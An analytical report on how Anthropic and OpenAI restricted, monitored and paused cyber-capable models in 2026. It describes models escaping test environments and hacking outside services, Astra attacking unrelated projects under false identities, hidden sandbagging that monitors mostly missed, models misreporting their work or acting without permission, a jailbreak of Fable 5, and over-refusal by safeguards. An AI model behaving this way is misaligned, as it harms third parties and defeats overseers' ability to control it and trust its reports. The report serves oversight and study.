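Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

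Partners were to use their head start over attackers to find and fix flaws in their own code. Anthropic monitored their use of the model with classifiers but didn't block flagged requests, because a defender often has to build an exploit to prove a flaw is real. The company planned to block such requests for most users of any later public model.

During the head start, the model reports possible flaws, people check that they are real and tell the software's maintainers, the maintainers write patches, and users install them. Attackers can exploit a flaw until users install its patch. A patch that few people have installed can even help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. A model that writes exploits quickly leaves users less time to update.

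The model made the first step, finding flaws, very fast. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

The later steps were much slower, particularly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A joint industry report described by CyberScoop warned that organisations would probably be overwhelmed in the near term, as attackers using AI exploited flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

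Anthropic keeps a public count for open-source projects. Openwall (2026), which hosts a software security mailing list, recorded the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, including some that other Claude models found, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true position is probably somewhat better, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, many of the reports cover minor problems, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, so some are false alarms. But the number of unpatched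 flaws roughly tripled while the restriction was supposed to be helping.

Companies repaired their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use. So repairs were limited mostly by engineers' time, and organisations that could pay for more of it gained more from the head start.

### Keeping the weights and widening access

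The head start also depends on nobody stealing the weights. Partners used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service or one of three cloud platforms and never received a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could end their access. OpenAI could not have done this with GPT-2, because each stage of the release permanently put another set of weights on the internet.

A thief who took the Mythos weights would have the full model with no monitoring. Under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic doesn't promise to stop the most capable state-backed thieves, who are among those who would most want a tool for breaking into computers. So this condition was weaker than it might seem from the short list of partners.

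On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it chose them because it estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, but that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for a general release.

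A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Tuning the classifiers conservatively also made the problem easier, because a filter that is allowed to refuse ordinary security work doesn't have to tell a defender from an attacker.

### One model, two kinds of access

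Fable 5 is available to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. They differ only in their safeguards. When someone uses Fable 5, a small detector called a probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of hacking. If it finds any, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. If it is, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

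Anthropic tested the safeguards on a benchmark that measures how far a model gets towards exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns. Fable 5 is therefore about as useful for hacking as Opus 4.8, unless someone gets past the classifiers. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and requests for help building rival frontier models.

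Dividing access this way let Anthropic give the public a model that was better at nearly everything while withholding one set of skills. OpenAI couldn't do this with GPT-2 because it could only choose which size of model to publish, so withholding the dangerous uses meant withholding all the others too. But Anthropic's restriction depends on classifiers, which millions of people can try to bypass.

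Three days after the launch, the US government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both new models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Fortune (2026) called the order the most significant US intervention yet in an AI company's operations.

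Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding more often.

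Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, keep the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Security teams and biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted version, Mythos 5.2. It costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $40 per million output tokens, down from the $25 and $125 that Anthropic's first partners paid for Mythos Preview.

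### How long the ability stayed scarce

Leaving aside the June suspension, the public waited two months for a model as capable as Mythos Preview in most respects. After almost eight months, it is still waiting for one as capable at hacking, because Anthropic gives the unrestricted version only to organisations it has vetted.

The skill itself has spread further than that suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares recent models on two cybersecurity tests. Opus 5.5, an ordinary commercial model from September, scores 67.6 and 81.3 percent with its safeguards off, ahead of the 61.7 and 78.3 percent scored by Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. So within about six months Anthropic was selling the public a model that probably had Mythos Preview's hacking ability, with safeguards on.

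OpenAI may have caught up sooner. In June, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested, still trailed Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by 1 July the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The request suggests that officials had similar worries about both models, but it doesn't establish that the models were equally capable. OpenAI also restricts the most advanced cyber functions of the later GPT-6 Astra.

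The head start lasts as long as every company with such a model restricts it. It ends when someone publishes the weights of an equivalent model, because users can then remove the safeguards. Its length therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in 2024 and, using its composite index, at about three months on average in 2025. A three-month lag from the April announcement would have ended the head start in July 2026, and a twelve-month lag would end it in April 2027.

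The shorter estimate is probably too short for this ability. An open-weight model can match a closed one on general benchmarks and still be worse at a difficult specialty like writing exploits. Restricting access also slows imitation, since developers can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic has an interest in making the danger sound close, but its range fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's longer estimate.

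(Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, also reproduced the findings in the Amazon report. Since Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration, this says little about how close Kimi was to Mythos.)

A fair guess is that withholding Mythos Preview kept its hacking ability out of open-weight models for six months to a year. At three patches a day, open-source maintainers would fix roughly 600 to 1,200 of the reported flaws in that time. Those fixes would be worth having if maintainers started with the worst flaws, but they would cover only a small part of what Anthropic has already reported. So for open-source software, money for maintainers would probably do more good than withholding the model for a few more months.

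### The case against choosing defenders privately

Some critics thought the restriction was mainly publicity, as others had thought about GPT-2's limited release. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched.

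Claude Mythos Preview did attract attention. Shares in several security companies fell by 5 to 11 percent after Anthropic accidentally published a draft describing the model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders could check little at first. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, noted that Anthropic claimed at launch to have found thousands of serious flaws but named only one with a public identifier.

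Schneier is right about the patches and partly right about finding flaws, where Anthropic's own figures give Mythos Preview only a modest lead over Opus 4.8. His case is weaker if he means that the model was nothing special, because its lead in writing exploits is enormous and the UK institute's tests also put it ahead. Anthropic has since made its claims easier to check by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before it can safely release the details, so that anyone can later confirm that it didn't invent or alter the finding in the meantime. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94 percent as real. Anthropic hires those firms, but maintainers provide a further check because they have every reason to complain about bogus reports.

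The limited release also gave a head start to its launch partners, which included some of the richest companies in the world. They could secure their products months before smaller competitors could. Starting with them made sense because a flaw in Windows or in Amazon's cloud endangers everyone who depends on it, including those competitors. The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, so they couldn't use the model to build other products.

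That reasoning supports the choice of partners better than the division of the money. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in usage credits as in donations to open-source security, although open-source maintainers were the ones falling behind. Anthropic has since announced grants for open-source projects, some specifically for patching, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Small organisations still face a barrier. SecurityWeek reports that Glasswing members must meet strict security requirements, and the organisations that most need help with security are often least able to meet them.

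The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic, a private company, decided whose systems to protect first. Its threshold of 100 million people affected is sensible for protecting the most people, but a small country's hospital network or tax office would never meet it. Nobody elected Anthropic to make that choice, and rejected applicants had no public body to appeal to.

Letting a government choose who gets early access wouldn't make the choice neutral. When the US government began to restore access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, it approved some US organisations first, while Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait. Anthropic has called for a legal process that would let the government block unsafe releases on clear technical grounds. Such a process could also set public criteria for early access, with some places for foreign defenders and small organisations. No such process existed in April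 2026, and if Anthropic had refused to choose, it would have had to give the model to everyone, including attackers, or to no one.

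## GPT-6 Astra: a model that reached OpenAI's highest cyber-risk tier

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra under a rule it had written more than a year earlier, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by choice. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached Critical, the top tier of its framework, which sets conditions for developing a model as well as for releasing one. The company paused some of its work, strengthened its safeguards and released Astra on 3 September, limiting access to the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

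### The rules for a Critical model

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applied to Astra. It concerns severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a May 2026 document on its new legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

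OpenAI closely follows three kinds of ability, which it calls Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, an ability must be measurable and must open a plausible route to severe harm that the tools of 2021 did not provide. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI keeps a second list, the Research Categories, for abilities that it can't yet measure well or that could weaken its safeguards. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

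Each Tracked Category has two tiers. For cybersecurity, they work as follows.

| | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General meaning | The model makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous | The model opens a new route to severe harm, without precedent |
| Ability in cybersecurity | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Building working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
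| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development, and have safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use | Have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release |

An appendix describes security controls and safeguards that could meet a High standard. OpenAI had not written a Critical standard, so the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified one. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

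The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts can supply evidence but cannot vote.

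### From the first warning to release

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert opinion and a few days of tests. It acted without waiting for proof, as it had a year earlier with ChatGPT agent's biological capabilities.

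| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work on it that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
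| 3 September | Released Astra |

The pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the two-week pause covered its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, many other jobs involving Astra were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems.

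The threshold was only one cause of these measures. In July, during a test, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused training for two weeks to secure its training systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, but also quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI would probably have paused some training even if Astra had scored lower.

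The steps OpenAI took on 7 August were more clearly a response to the threshold. It stopped work on Astra that did not meet the new controls and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools, not only during RL training and tests. Work that met the controls could continue, so OpenAI does not appear to have halted Astra's development.

OpenAI had published no release date, so the 27 days between the first announcement and the release are not the length of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the timing was unclear on 7 August. On 1 September, two days before the launch, OpenAI still declined to give a date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

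OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of "plans to delay the release".

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, which was in the High tier. One public benchmark measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tested.

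OpenAI suspected that this score was too high, because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it recalled. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that first became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

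The most direct evidence came from laboratory trials on real software. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra took 29 hours to break through the defences of a widely used browser. The specialists then noticed that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. In a separate trial, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

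Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the company's seven hardest challenges.

These results leave room for argument, since the Critical definition calls for attacks on "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to stay in the lower tier could have pointed to Irregular's findings and kept Astra at High. OpenAI chose the tier that cost it more work. (The choice also had some commercial appeal, because the label tells customers how capable the model is.)

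OpenAI put Astra in the High tier for biology, again as a precaution. It judged Astra to be below High for AI self-improvement, the category most closely related to the pace of progress. A model reaches High in that category when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The lower rating is a little surprising, given that OpenAI's research organisation has logged about three agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. OpenAI's evidence for it is that Astra still fails some difficult debugging tasks and has shown its skill at training models only on a small scale.

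A High rating for self-improvement would have changed little, since it requires only stronger security. Worries about hacking and loss of control led to the training pauses in August. The self-improvement category, which was written to catch accelerating research, played no part in them.

### Safeguards during development

OpenAI had a reason to protect Astra before release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A model that can break out of well-defended software is dangerous inside a company if it does things nobody asked for.

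The new controls encrypt saved copies of Astra, limit who can access them, and cut riskier work off from the internet. OpenAI also restricted staff use of Astra models as coding agents at first, and required the models to pass behavioural tests before wider use. Anthropic had introduced a similar 24-hour check for Mythos Preview.

Monitoring changed the most. Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which investigate it. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to stop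 the work.

Under those targets, a harmful action could continue for about an hour. That is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed for its first successful attack on the browser, but long enough to delete or leak data. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work uses.

The system card's section on internal deployment omits the date internal use began and the number of users. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes the start date. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long staff had Astra before its release, or how much research the company did with it during that time.

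### Safeguards for the released model

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something on its own. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it runs classifiers that look for misuse in conversations and in the model's internal activity. Refusals are stricter for accounts that seem risky. Another monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions as it works, and can stop a task that appears to go beyond what the user wanted.

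The table gives OpenAI's results for the two models without most of these outer layers.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused a jailbreak attempt that sought help with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted in a very hard hacking test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

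The first comparison is biased in Astra's favour, because OpenAI's attacking programs had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise them.

Four private red-teaming companies attacked the model with its safeguards on, and could see which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI, which had the advantage of access to Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it added mitigations and kept testing them.

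The zero in the second row needs more caution. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects unrelated to the test, for instance by inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

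Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified what was wrong with them. The result is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it knows the target is fake. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. Either way, Astra left the planted system alone in all of OpenAI's tests but attacked outside targets in a different test, so OpenAI's tests can't support a general claim that Astra respects limits.

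Harm can also occur before the monitor reacts, because it runs alongside the model rather than approving each step. For some kinds of requests through OpenAI's API, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on reading it. The company's release-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor this way than Sol.

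One reason is that Astra often writes less, and another is that it has much more control over what it writes. OpenAI told models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating between capital and small letters. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

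Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK institute measured a 50 percent time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on mathematics problems that it had to answer immediately, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in its training data.

These abilities matter for the tiers because each threshold in the framework relies on tests in which the model tries its best. OpenAI told both Sol and Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged in secret. There is no sign that Astra sandbagged without being told to, and its placement in the top tier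 makes it unlikely that it did so on its hacking tests. But OpenAI will have more trouble knowing whether Astra's successors are trying their best.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. It also said that when it ordered Astra to attack the planted system, monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack. It added that Astra seemed unable to hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

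The argument from better behaviour is partly circular. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks by reading the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less, some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect. The test with the planted system avoids this problem because it measures what the model did.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. In 41 to 51 percent of Apollo's runs, depending on the effort setting, Astra wrote that it was being tested. Apollo therefore thought that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence either way.

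OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it hasn't specified, unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well.

### Who got the hacking abilities, and who lost work

On 3 September, OpenAI gave all users the same underlying model but with different permissions. Ordinary users can ask Astra about security, but OpenAI blocks them from using it to search for flaws on a large scale or build complex exploits. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted organisations and for individuals who verify their identity and secure their accounts.

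OpenAI tested Astra on building proofs that a flaw is exploitable, which defenders often need. It completed 2.4 percent of these tasks with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. For authorised mock attacks, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. On a separate set of advanced requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent even with Daybreak Blue.

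So a security engineer without special access gets almost no help proving that a flaw is real, even in their own software. According to Axios, OpenAI conceded before the launch that the restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI's checks also affect people who have nothing to do with security. The company warned that they might slow, pause or stop harmless work, especially when an agent runs for a long time. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue. A company that uses Astra through the programming interface has no such option, and its task ends. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 are less disruptive because, on most interfaces, an older model answers requests that the classifiers block.

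A monitor that looks for rare behaviour will inevitably stop some legitimate work. Suppose Astra seriously misbehaves as often as it did in the simulated coding tasks, about 6 times in 10,000. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90 percent of these cases and wrongly stops 0.5 percent of all other tasks (both rates are invented). In a million tasks, it would correctly stop more than 500 and wrongly stop about 5,000, so roughly nine in ten interruptions would affect legitimate work.

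SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol. It also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. On 22 September it also released a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, which is in the High tier and has the older safeguards, so users who could manage with a less capable model could avoid some of the new checks.

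### Did the top tier do its job?

There is a good case that OpenAI's tier system worked. OpenAI had described a dangerous ability in advance, tested for it, and stopped some of its work within a day of deciding that Astra might have it. It then used considerable computing power for monitoring and sold a product with much less hacking ability than the model has. Axios called this a reversal of roles because Anthropic, usually the more cautious company in public, had six months earlier withdrawn its own promise to pause.

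OpenAI had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February and had improved its safeguards with each launch, so it already had safeguards to build on in August. The framework calls for this kind of early preparation, so finishing in four weeks doesn't count against OpenAI either.

The case against is that OpenAI privately set the condition and privately judged whether it had met it. The framework required the company to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, although it had expected to update it before any model became Critical. By then, OpenAI was already running some of Astra's training under the new controls, and it released the model 16 days later. Its announcements detail what it did for Astra but give no general Critical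 standard that an outsider could apply to the next model.

Given the rule's purpose, OpenAI could fairly argue that the strict controls it introduced in August were the standard, even if it had not yet written them into the framework. But that would mean the company worked out what the top tier required after a model had reached it, when it also had a product to launch.

The remaining test was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), ailabwatch objected that this phrase could fit any level of danger and so means very little. The framework partly addresses the objection by directing OpenAI to choose a measure for each safeguard and a score it must reach. The public system card includes many measurements but not those required scores. For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the jailbreak attempts, but readers can't tell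 whether a rate of 80 percent would have stopped the launch.

The decline in monitorability was the clearest bad news in the card, and it concerned a safeguard that OpenAI relies on, but the company had published no limit on how far monitorability could fall. OpenAI weighed the decline against other evidence and went ahead with the release. That may well have been right, but the same leadership that wanted to release Astra also appointed the advisers and made the decision. The outside testers could publish their findings but could not block the release.

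Astra's risk tier clearly changed the safeguards and who got access to its hacking abilities, and it probably changed the release date. It had a smaller effect on the pace of research. Six days before Astra's release, OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which was for later versions of the model. A revised framework could make the top tier a stricter limit on release by stating, before the next model is ready, which test results would prevent that model's release.

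## Pauses in training and internal use: OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

A rule about release can't prevent harm from a model that is still in training or available only to a company's own staff. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, during a test, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face and four other services. On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI paused some of its training after each incident. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model, and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

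### How a model can do harm before release

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model can learn to earn its reward in a way its developers did not intend, such as by cheating on an assessment. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the model can run code and reach a network, its attempts to cheat may affect real computer systems.

Training also gives rare behaviour many chances to occur. Claude Mythos Preview reached the internet in about 0.01 percent of its training episodes. At that rate, a hypothetical training run of ten million episodes would produce about 1,000 such episodes. Companies often test a model with its safeguards removed, so a test can be riskier than a launch.

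Internal use has its own dangers because staff give models access that customers' models don't have. OpenAI considered internal use and frontier RL training its riskiest work because both can combine a very capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network connections.

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited and more secure way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume. The two-week pause in RL training and the August restrictions on GPT-6 Astra were in addition to these measures. OpenAI says that securing its research systems caused great cost and delay, but gives no figures.

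Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios. But Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had already paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that came to light in late July. The company has also built a system that monitors a model as it works, blocks apparent attempts to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The August statement may have been true of the safeguards in place by then, but Anthropic had evidently needed a pause too.

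### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Stopping internal use affects the pace of research because the company's researchers lose the models' help as well as the training run.

Training resumed on 1 October, about 11 days after the incident. The public learned of the pause while it was under way. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. If the full pause began only then, it lasted about six days.

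OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, but it published no test for when it had met this condition. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company tightened security and barred internet access for frontier model training. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before it resumed training.

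One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web depends on. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one. The pause therefore produced at least one security improvement that people outside OpenAI could confirm.

Outsiders could confirm much less about OpenAI's own systems. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. On 23 October, OpenAI announced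 that it had resumed training, which had by then been running for three weeks.

The September incident also bears on OpenAI's decision to resume work in August. On 18 August, the company described new controls meant to keep one compromised job from giving a model unauthorised access to the internet. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run, and about three weeks after that, a research model reached the internet. OpenAI was still rolling out some of the controls in August, so they may not have covered the system that failed, and the company says it contained the incident. Even so, at least one part of its research environment was not secure after it had judged its safeguards good enough to resume a great deal of work.

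An incident caused this pause, and no capability threshold was involved. Reuters describes the model only as a research model and does not report what happened to it. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. That is probably realistic, since this was its second halt in three months.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

During the same pause, OpenAI abandoned a model it had nearly finished preparing for release and turned to making its successors safer. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra would not appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October as planned, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day.

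GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead without asking permission. It sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

These were failures of behaviour, but OpenAI's tiers mainly sort models by ability. A model that is no better at hacking than its predecessor can still be less safe to release if it is more likely to use its abilities in ways nobody asked for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that development had to be safe both inside the company and after a model reached users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI has not said what score on its honesty tests would have been good enough, so this was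 a decision by its leadership, based on test results.

It is also one of the few cases in which outsiders know roughly when a company had meant to release a model. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved Astra than if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol did go on sale. According to OpenAI figures relayed in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

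Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra changed which model the public got and delayed the release by a few weeks, but doesn't seem to have set OpenAI back much. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop it, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked, though the commercial reason doesn't make the safety concern less genuine.

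### Anthropic's four measures

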